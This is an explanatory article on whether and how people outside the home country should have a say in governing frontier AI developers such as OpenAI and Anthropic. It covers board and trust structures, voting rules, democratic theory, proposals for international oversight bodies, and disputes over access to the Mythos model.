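# International representation in the governance of global AI companies and proposals for multinational oversight bodies

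## Who controls a frontier AI company, and what international representation means

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are American. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both based in San Francisco but have customers all over the world. International representation means that people from several countries, or people chosen by several countries or regions, take part in the decisions of such a company or of a body that oversees it. Proposals range from adding one or two foreign directors to an existing board to creating an international organisation that would own the most advanced systems outright.

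### Worldwide use, national control

In early November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Where those users live is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person, so a small country with heavy users can rank above a much larger one with light users. Total users by country have to come from outside estimates and from what executives tell reporters. Muppidi's *OpenAI’s International Conundrum* reported an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that nearly 90% of users were outside the United States and Canada. ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users at the time, so that share was roughly 800 million people.

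India is the clearest single case. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there, second only to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. By November, India had the most weekly users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reported that the head of OpenAI's Indian business claimed the user base there had doubled since January but gave no total. If January's number was near 100 million, roughly one in six ChatGPT users is now in India.

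Claude's use is also mostly foreign, though here the United States is well ahead of every other country. In figures from September 2025 Anthropic attributed 21.6% of the use of its Claude.ai service to the United States, which leaves almost four fifths for everyone else. India came next, and a later brief from Anthropic, based on conversations in November 2025, gave it 5.8%. (These are shares of use, not of people, so they do not compare directly with the ChatGPT numbers.)

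Being a user doesn't give any of these people a vote in either company. They also have less influence as customers than one would expect from their numbers, because only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it and users outside the United States generally bring in much less advertising money, as The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* pointed out.

### What shareholders, directors, executives and regulators decide

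In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The board oversees the business and chooses the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss. Executives run the company from day to day. Regulators are outside the company and decide what the law requires of it.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in Brazil. Its executives choose the date, the price and the safeguards. The board could ask for the safety tests and order a delay, but boards leave most product decisions to executives. Shareholders would normally have no vote on the release, though those who disliked it could later try to elect other directors. A Brazilian regulator, acting under Brazilian law, could demand changes or ban the product in Brazil, but it could not appoint a director or decide what the company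 does in Argentina.

Brazil is a host country in this case, meaning one where the company operates or has users. The home country is where the company is incorporated and headquartered, and its law governs the board. The home government can also influence the rest of the world. Washington, for example, can affect what developers abroad are able to build by restricting exports of AI chips. A host country with a large market can have some of the same influence, because a company may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to build separate products. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect" when the rule comes from the European Union. The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, treats such unilateral regulation as a real alternative to founding new international bodies. This alternative is much better for the European Union than for a country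 whose market a developer could afford to leave.

Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose covers people in every country, and a teacher in Lagos who depends on Claude is plausibly among those the company materially affects.

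The teacher still cannot vote or sue. Under Delaware's statute, which governs Anthropic, directors owe no enforceable duty to the people whose interests they weigh. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance those interests, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The corporate form allows directors to put foreign users' interests ahead of some profit but does not require them to, and it does not change who chooses the directors.

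Who makes that choice depends on voting rights, which need not match ownership. Anthropic lists one class of stock with one vote per share and another, held mainly by strategic business partners, with no votes except where the law requires them. A single share, which will belong to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. A foreign fund could therefore own a lot of non-voting stock without being able to elect any directors. Anthropic and OpenAI also each have an unusual body above the board. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. A proposal for international representation therefore has to specify which body it covers.

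### Four meanings of representation

A proposal for international representation also has to specify the kind of representation. People use the word for at least four arrangements, and an advocate can ask for one while a company supplies another. Suppose a developer announces that India will have a voice in its governance.

The company might appoint a director from India. Political theorists call this descriptive representation, because the director shares a characteristic, here nationality, with the people being represented. Or it might appoint someone who isn't Indian but knows India well, such as an economist from Chicago who has spent twenty years studying Indian labour markets. This director brings expertise, and may be more useful when the board discusses how AI will affect call centres in Manila and Bengaluru.

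In a third arrangement, Indians choose the member. The Indian government could appoint someone, or Indian users could elect someone. This is a constituency seat, meaning one filled by a defined group, and only this arrangement gives the member a mandate from anyone in India. Who chooses still matters a good deal, because a government's nominee speaks for the government, which in some countries is unelected, and an electorate of ChatGPT users would exclude people who are affected by the technology but don't use it.

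Lastly, the company could consult people by convening a panel in Bengaluru, surveying its users or inviting comments on a draft policy. Consultation can reach far more people than a board seat can, and it may reveal problems that no director would have thought of. But the people consulted have no vote, so the company can still decide as it likes. *International AI Institutions* cites an argument by Veale and colleagues that many "AI for Good" initiatives have fallen into a "paradox of participation", in which people from poorer countries take part superficially, without the resources or structural changes that would let them take part meaningfully.

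A foreign appointment is the easiest of these for companies to announce and the most easily mistaken for a mandate. A person has a mandate when a group has authorised them to act for it and, usually, can call them to account afterwards. Holding a country's passport does not meet either condition. If the shareholders of an American company elect a Kenyan director, they can remove her but Kenya cannot. Her legal duties are to the company and its shareholders, and she would be in legal trouble if she voted for Kenya's interests at the company's expense. It is also unclear what voting for Kenya's interests would involve, since Kenyans disagree with one another about AI, as people do elsewhere. Members of many international bodies accept this openly and serve in a personal capacity, meaning as individuals without instructions from a government or an employer.

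Foreign directors can still be useful. A director who grew up outside the United States may notice that a safety test covers only English, or know which ministry to call in a crisis. But these are reasons to value her judgement and experience, and they apply almost as strongly to the economist from Chicago.

### A seat and a vote that counts

If the three members from abroad do hold mandates and vote together on a board of nine, the voting rule determines whether they can stop a proposal. Under a simple majority, a proposal needs five votes, which the other six members can supply. Under a three-quarters rule, it needs seven (three quarters of nine is 6.75, rounded up), so the other six cannot pass it alone. The three are then a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can stop a decision. In general, if a board has *n* members and a proposal needs *k* votes, the blocking minority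 is *n* − *k* + 1.

| Rule on a nine-member board | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Can three members block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 | No |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 | No |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 | Yes |

The table assumes that all nine members vote. It also understates the influence of three votes when the other six members are divided. Under a simple majority, the three decide the outcome whenever two, three or four of the others are in favour. If each of the six voted by coin toss, that would happen in 50 of the 64 combinations, or 78% of the time. Under the three-quarters rule, the three would decide the outcome in only 22 combinations, or 34%, because a proposal that needs seven votes often fails whatever the three do.

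Directors' votes are not random, however. If the same shareholders chose the six, those directors will probably agree on whatever the shareholders care about most. The other three then cannot affect the result under a simple majority, but they have a veto under the three-quarters rule. A high threshold therefore protects a minority when it is most isolated. The three can block changes to the charter, but they cannot make the company do anything new. Their veto also covers only the matters that the rules reserve for a three-quarters vote. If selling the company needs three quarters and releasing a model needs no vote at all, the three can block the sale but not the release.

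Control also depends on who can change the rules or replace the members. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust that elects a majority of the board. If that reading is right, electing the majority does not give the trust final control.

### What a multinational oversight body could do

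The alternative to seats inside a company is a multinational oversight body, an institution with members from several countries that advises AI developers, sets standards for them, inspects them or owns them. *International AI Institutions* is the fullest survey of such proposals up to 2023 and sorts 49 of them into seven models. Most of the precedents it covers are organisations of states, so a seat usually belongs to a government. This is representation by mandate, though the public is represented only indirectly, through its government.

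The mildest function of an international body is to give advice. The review's first model, scientific consensus-building, is based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments and aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral". Ho and colleagues proposed a similar Commission on Frontier AI. It could not stop a release, which is partly why governments might agree to it. One objection in the review is that nearly two decades of international assessments preceded the climate panel, and scientists agree less about AI's risks than about the climate. Another, from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, is that climate researchers can measure the atmosphere, while researchers on digital technology often need information that companies decline to share. Even an advisory body may therefore need some power over companies to get that information.

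Two of the models set standards, one by building political agreement on norms and the other by coordinating national policy and regulation. The looser versions resemble the G7, a club of rich democracies, and the stricter ones resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues wanted an international organisation to certify countries, not companies, with trade barriers against any country that failed or whose suppliers used AI from uncertified places. This would affect developers through their home governments. Chowdhury preferred a body that could bind companies directly and even halt the use of a model, funded by unconditional contributions from AI companies. Membership is difficult to settle in all such schemes. A body open to everyone may agree only on weak standards that all members accept, but one that leaves out China might set rules for only half of the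 industry. Von Ingersleben found that Chinese and American engineers readily cooperate on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones, which suggests starting with technical standards.

Inspection belongs to the model that the review calls enforcement of standards or restrictions. This model depends on verification, in which outsiders check that a state or company is keeping to agreed rules. Its usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Altman himself, with colleagues, has called for an authority that could inspect advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Under Gutierrez's design, member states would decide by supermajority, the organisation could issue alerts about dangerous systems, and developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board. Drexel and Depp doubt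 that states would ever agree to inspection this intrusive. Howard objects to the goal itself because he thinks central control over who may have advanced AI would entrench the companies that are already powerful.

The fifth model, emergency response, falls between these functions. Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board would coordinate national regulators and keep technology companies from "hiding behind corporate domiciles". Host countries make a similar complaint about American developers.

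Ownership is the most far-reaching form of international representation. Most proposals for joint international research are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run together, and would add a public laboratory alongside the private ones. LAION, an open-source AI group, asked for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced processors, overseen by elected institutions in the participating countries. Miotti's much more drastic proposal would give a consortium the world's only advanced AI laboratory and ban everyone else's systems above a set amount of computing power. Dewey suggested a similar monopoly but conceded that it might be politically impossible.

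The last model, the distribution of benefits, can also involve ownership. Ho and colleagues suggested a collaborative that would buy or build AI systems with members' pooled money and spread access to them. But a country can receive access to an AI model, even for free, without any say over how the developer trains it or when the access ends.

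## Arguments for and against giving people outside the home country a say

Advocates of international representation make four arguments, which concern democracy, knowledge that home-country directors lack, harm across borders, and the home government's power over the company. Someone can accept one and reject the rest, and not all of them justify giving people abroad a board seat.

### The people a decision affects

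The democratic argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, and since a frontier AI developer's decisions affect people in nearly every country, people in nearly every country should have a say in them.

Political philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. Much of its appeal is its simplicity, as Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle*. It also addresses an old puzzle about democracy. A group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first need to know who may vote. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that the usual answers, such as shared territory or nationality, make sense only as rough stand-ins for shared interests. People who live near one another usually affect one another, but an AI company's users live all over the world, so territory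 is a poor stand-in here.

Whom a decision affects can depend on what is decided. Suppose a developer is choosing whether its next voice product will speak Swahili or Hausa. Swahili would matter mostly to East Africans and Hausa mostly to people in Nigeria and Niger, so nobody can draw up the list of voters before the choice is made. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But the developer could also choose Tamil, or nothing, so the list grows to include nearly everyone on nearly every decision. Goodin accepted that conclusion. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, agrees that his expansive reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for.

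A worldwide electorate would be unreasonable for setting parking fees in Leeds, but it is more reasonable for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. The principle is still over-inclusive in another way, because if effects abroad are enough to earn a say, people everywhere also have a claim to one on the boards of oil companies and chipmakers, and in American elections. An advocate who wants foreign seats at Anthropic but not at the Federal Reserve needs some reason beyond the principle itself.

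One reply is to give everyone a say but not an equal one. Angell and Huseby compare several ways of weighting votes, including the Independent Proportionality Criterion, under which a person's share of the vote is the decision's effect on her divided by the sum of its effects on everyone. Suppose a company plans to withdraw a model on which 100 staff at a Nairobi hospital depend, and 9,000 casual users elsewhere would each lose a tenth as much as each staff member. Equal voting would give the staff 100 of 9,100 votes, or about 1%. Under the criterion, each staff member's vote would count ten times as much as a casual user's, so the staff would hold 1,000 of 10,000 votes, or 10%.

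Goodin and Tanasoca's competing rule, the Equal Quantum Criterion, gives each person the same total voting power to divide among decisions as she likes. The hospital staff could use all of theirs on this one vote. But people whose lives depend on many foreign decisions would have to spread their votes more thinly than people who depend on few. The proportional rule also requires someone to measure the effects, and the company, which has most of the data, has a stake in the result.

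The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those who have to obey the rule in question. Vuko Andrić defends it with a conceptual argument from platitudes about democracy in a volume by Goodin, Miller and colleagues (2022). It includes far fewer people. A user in Jakarta must follow Anthropic's usage policy or risk losing her account, so the company does in a way make rules for her, though she agreed to them and can leave. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses his job to Claude has never had to obey Anthropic. The principle therefore gives her a weak claim to a say and him none, which seems backwards if the aim is to protect people from power they cannot escape. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstructed the most credible version of the principle, still found serious difficulties, and suggested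 treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

Philosophers developed both principles mainly for laws, and a defender of ordinary companies will object that corporate boards are different from legislatures. Shareholders put up the money, customers consent by paying, and the law limits what the company may do to everyone else. The worker in Manila is a problem for this objection too, since he neither invested nor bought anything, and he cannot vote on the American law that governs the company. He probably has some claim. But Goodin also considered what to do when the people affected by a decision cannot all have a vote on it, including limiting what a group may decide alone and compensating the outsiders it harms. Either might help the worker more than having someone he doesn't know on a board in San Francisco.

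### Whose opinions models reflect

The argument from knowledge is that members from other countries would supply some of the understanding that a model's makers lack. It assumes that makers understand their own society best, and that a model serves people badly when its makers do not understand them. It does not depend on a theory of democracy.

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues, 2024) measured part of the misfit by comparing five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative survey data from 107 countries and territories. The models answered ten survey questions on matters such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. All five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told to answer as an average person from a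 given country, the three most recent models came closer to the real answers in 71–81% of countries and territories.

Anthropic's own researchers had found a similar bias a year earlier. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's answers to 2,556 international survey questions with public opinion in different countries. By default, the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers. The models in both studies are now long out of date, so the studies are better evidence of the direction of the bias, and of how to find it, than of its present size.

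The Anthropic study weakens the argument that foreign board members would fix the bias. Staff at an American company found it with a survey, without needing a foreign director to point it out. A survey can also cover 107 countries, far more than a board could represent. A director from Delhi may know little about Peru, and perhaps not much about a village in Bihar. The bias probably comes from work that directors have little part in, such as selecting training text and instructing the people who rate a model's answers.

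A better case for the seat is that somebody has to decide what to do about a bias once the company has found it. Matching each country's average opinion is not obviously right. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a model that shared the majority's view of it would fit the survey better and serve gay users worse. The company could match local opinion, hold to one set of values everywhere, or have the model avoid giving a view, and at present its executives and researchers choose. A board could demand an account of that choice, and a member from abroad is more likely to think of asking. This is a real gain but a modest one, and hired experts could provide much of it. (Studies of foreign directors in ordinary multinationals have found costs as well as benefits.)

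### Who got Mythos first

A company may understand foreigners' interests and still put other people's first. Its decisions can expose people abroad to a risk or deny them a protection, and those people can neither remove the directors nor sue them. If people harmed by a decision should have some way to make the decision-makers take that harm into account, then people abroad need a say. Anthropic's distribution of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, is a good recent test of this argument.

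Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that the company would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker could use it as readily as a defender. Eleven named partners, all with headquarters in the United States, would use it for defence. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

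Within ten days, the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing for access to Mythos so that they could look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks would get the model within a week, according to Anthropic's head for the region. In late April, four large American banks besides JPMorgan reportedly had access, while senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European bank that did, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. In May, Japan's three largest banks were about to become the first Japanese companies with access, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. On 2 June, Anthropic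 added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because every additional organisation with such a model is another place from which it might leak. The company said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, a measure that includes people in any country. Much of the benefit also reached other countries without anyone there having access to the model. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which is widely used video software. Once the maintainers had fixed these flaws, the repairs worked equally well in every country.

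But this does not cover software that only one company runs. Razorpay's payment system may contain flaws that no American partner will ever look for, whereas JPMorgan could check its own code from the start. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A head start of a few months was therefore a large part of what it could offer.

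Foreign directors could have pressed for a published rule on the order of access, based perhaps on how many people depend on a system and how weak its defences are, though they could not have let everyone in at once. Without such a rule, foreign companies had to appeal separately, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether British banks moved up the queue because of their readiness, importance or connections. Anthropic partly addressed this complaint in October, when it moved to three tiers of access for which security teams can apply. In April it had also suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. The argument supports such a body more than it supports board seats, because rationing access is a continuous technical job and directors meet only occasionally.

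### A check on the home government

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

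American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use the model, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. For Mythos 5, however, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks with the government about the remaining partners, including those abroad. The order had also cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, and by then it was not the newest model, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*.

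Advocates of international boards can argue from episodes like this that a home government can use a company for national ends. Directors who are all citizens of that country may share its government's outlook or fear its displeasure. Members from elsewhere have less reason to go along, so an international board would be harder to use as an instrument of policy. The worry extends beyond access to how a government uses the technology. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to attack computer systems, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

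A board cannot overrule a lawful government order. Anthropic objected publicly that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and had not followed a transparent process, but it complied the same day. A board with a foreign majority would have had to comply too. Because the order treated foreign nationals as the risk, it might also have stopped foreign directors from using the model they were supposed to govern.

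However, governments also get a lot by asking, and a board has more room in how it responds to requests. In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and shared details of its early users with the authorities, the South China Morning Post reported. Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards in exchange for the end of the export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further, promising designated government partners early access to important new models, staff to work alongside them and a significant amount of computing power.

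A board can bargain over terms like these, publish them or ask that other governments receive the same early access. Such access is plausible, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Foreign board members could therefore meaningfully constrain a government's requests, but they could do little about its orders. If the board resisted a request, the government could issue an order instead, though it would then have to defend the order in public and perhaps in court.

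### Secrecy, loyalty and capture

Export law also limits foreign members outside a crisis. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply to foreign employees, contractors or affiliates who use a controlled model even indirectly. A foreign director who read a detailed technical report on such a model might raise a similar problem. The ordinary rules exempt permanent residents, so a Kenyan with a green card could serve more easily than one who lives in Nairobi, but choosing US residents would cost the board some of the independence from Washington that it wanted. Companies can send secret matters to a committee of American citizens with security clearances, but this would exclude foreign members from overseeing work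 for intelligence agencies, where a check on the home government would matter most.

A director's duties to the company also bar her from taking instructions from the Brazilian government or telling its officials what she heard in a board meeting. On the board of a public benefit corporation, however, she could still argue that slow access harms Brazilians. The fiduciary objection therefore applies to government delegates but not to foreigners who serve in a personal capacity. Advocates who want delegates would have to put them in a separate body with its own duties. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have proposed independent oversight for AI companies.

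The worry about authoritarian states is harder to answer. If governments fill the seats, some will be governments that jail their critics. A state can also control a member it did not choose, for instance by threatening her relatives at home. American officials worry that military intelligence users in China and Russia could misuse frontier models, and they are unlikely to welcome a board member whom either state could pressure. Majority voting gives some protection against the vote of a member under a state's control, since one vote in nine seldom decides anything, but it does not stop that member from leaking secrets. Restricting seats to democracies would reduce the risk, but it would exclude more than a billion people in China alone and lose much of the democratic argument for outside representation. A partial answer is to let outside members decide questions that require no secrets,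 such as which languages to test or who should get access first.

Critics also expect an international board to be slow. Members' consultations at home, translation and time zones could delay a release decision by days or weeks. This would matter less in an emergency, because executives would act first under any kind of board, as they did on 12 June. Fast decisions at headquarters also do not guarantee fast access abroad. Foreign banks waited weeks for Mythos under a fast American process.

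Other critics fear that foreign members would change too little. A company with one foreign director could tell a parliament that it already has global oversight, and if the parliament believed it and dropped a bill, the appointment would have done harm. Whether a seat is a token depends on details such as whether the member sees the same documents as everyone else and can force a discussion or a public answer against the majority's wishes. Press releases tend to leave out these details.

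### Regulation as the alternative

Someone can accept that people abroad need protection and still think a board seat is the wrong way to provide it. India, for example, has its own parliament and courts, and can set rules for any model a company sells there without having to settle whether one director can represent 1.4 billion people. The all-subjected principle also supports this approach, since Indians elect the parliament whose laws they have to obey.

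For a product used within a country's borders, national regulation is better than representation in nearly every way. It is more democratic, a regulator can enforce it, and it does not depend on persuading eight other directors. But it is much better at blocking products than at securing access to them. Although Indian law can keep a dangerous model off the market, it cannot easily make Anthropic supply Mythos to Razorpay unless India threatens the company's other business there, which would also hurt Indian users. European law could not have reversed the June order either. National rules can also do little when a criminal in another country uses a model from a third to attack a hospital in the host country.

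In those cases a host country has to bargain with the company or the company's government. The European Union eventually gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU also had a very large market to bargain with. Malawi has no comparable leverage, so a standing right to take part would be worth far more to it than to the EU.

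## Who sits on the governing bodies of OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets its users abroad, or their governments, help choose its directors. The OpenAI Foundation sits above OpenAI's board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above Anthropic's, so a foreign member of either body could have more influence than a foreign director of either company.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has a lower and an upper board. The lower board oversees OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs ChatGPT. The upper board runs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them. The foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it through special rights. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed these rights in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general when it restructured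 in October 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. The only outsiders with much influence over this arrangement have been the attorneys general of California and Delaware, each elected by the voters of one American state. According to the foundation, they spent a year reviewing the restructuring and obtained commitments from OpenAI.

Many people sit on the boards of both the OpenAI foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." At least two people, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the foundation's board. Kolter chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board and the committee in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

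Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. Under the memorandum, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An advocate who could place only one foreign member at OpenAI should probably choose this committee.

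Legal authority may not be enough, though. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A board with a foreign majority would have had the same formal power and could have lost it just as quickly, because the staff and the money would still have been in San Francisco.

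### How Anthropic fills seven seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Shareholders elect three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four and can remove them. It does this through a single share of special Class T stock, which pays nothing and does not expire.

If the trustees decide by simple majority, three people can choose four of the seven directors, so each trustee's vote is unusually valuable, though its influence is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that in its filing Anthropic denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company and choose the people who oversee it. A trustee from Kenya who disliked the order in which Anthropic gave out Mythos could raise the matter with management or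 help to replace a director, but she could not change the order herself.

The founders control the other three seats through the single share that gives them a majority of the general vote. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that majority, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders even if every fund in Europe and Asia votes the same way. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two ways this could change. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share goes away once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

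Investors, including foreign ones, would then have a real say over the seats that the trust does not fill. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explained that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms after the founders' share ends. Staggered terms make it hard for anyone to replace a board quickly.

Because of the trust's control, Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The arrangement doesn't prevent the company from nominating a foreigner, but its managers have a say in whom it considers.

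The trust can lose its majority on Anthropic's board when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so the trust would have had to fill the vacancy before it could overrule management.

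### Terms, amendments and secrecy

Under the design that Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic.

The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the board or with the other stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without its consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. It also means that stockholders could weaken a body meant to be independent of financial interests.

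For years outsiders could not judge how serious this was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic had never published the trust's details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026, loops was still asking for the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might conceivably bind the trust to appoint particular directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's provisions as undisclosed four days before Anthropic filed to go public.

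Much of this complaint has been out of date since the filing of 26 October, which made public how large the founders' vote is, when it ends and which directors the trust elects. The filing also introduced Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz may have had those votes in mind when he concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people best placed to overrule Anthropic's independent trustees are all current or former Anthropic employees.

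Some of the practical rules are still unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in November that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. That decision probably matters most to people abroad, and a seat on the board or the trust would carry much less influence if management could make the decision without the directors.

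### The members and their careers

The table lists the members of both Anthropic bodies as of October 2026, when each had one vacant seat. It gives the countries where members have mainly worked because the companies' announcements tend to describe careers rather than citizenship. For example, Anthropic's notice on Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the OpenAI Foundation's on Christiano both describe a long career but don't mention citizenship.

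| Member | Body and who chose them | Career |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Board; shareholders | Anthropic's chief executive; United States |
| Daniela Amodei | Board; shareholders | Anthropic's president; United States |
| Yasmin Razavi | Board; investors with preferred shares | Venture capital; United States |
| Reed Hastings | Board; trust | Co-founder of Netflix; United States |
| Chris Liddell | Board; trust | Former Trump White House official; United States and New Zealand |
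| Vas Narasimhan | Board; trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis; Switzerland |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trust (chair); Anthropic's board, in 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; global health |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust; trustees | Head of a national security think tank; United States |
| Ben Bernanke | Trust; trustees | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve; United States |
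| Christopher Stubbs | Trust; trustees | Harvard physicist; United States, with work on an observatory in Chile |

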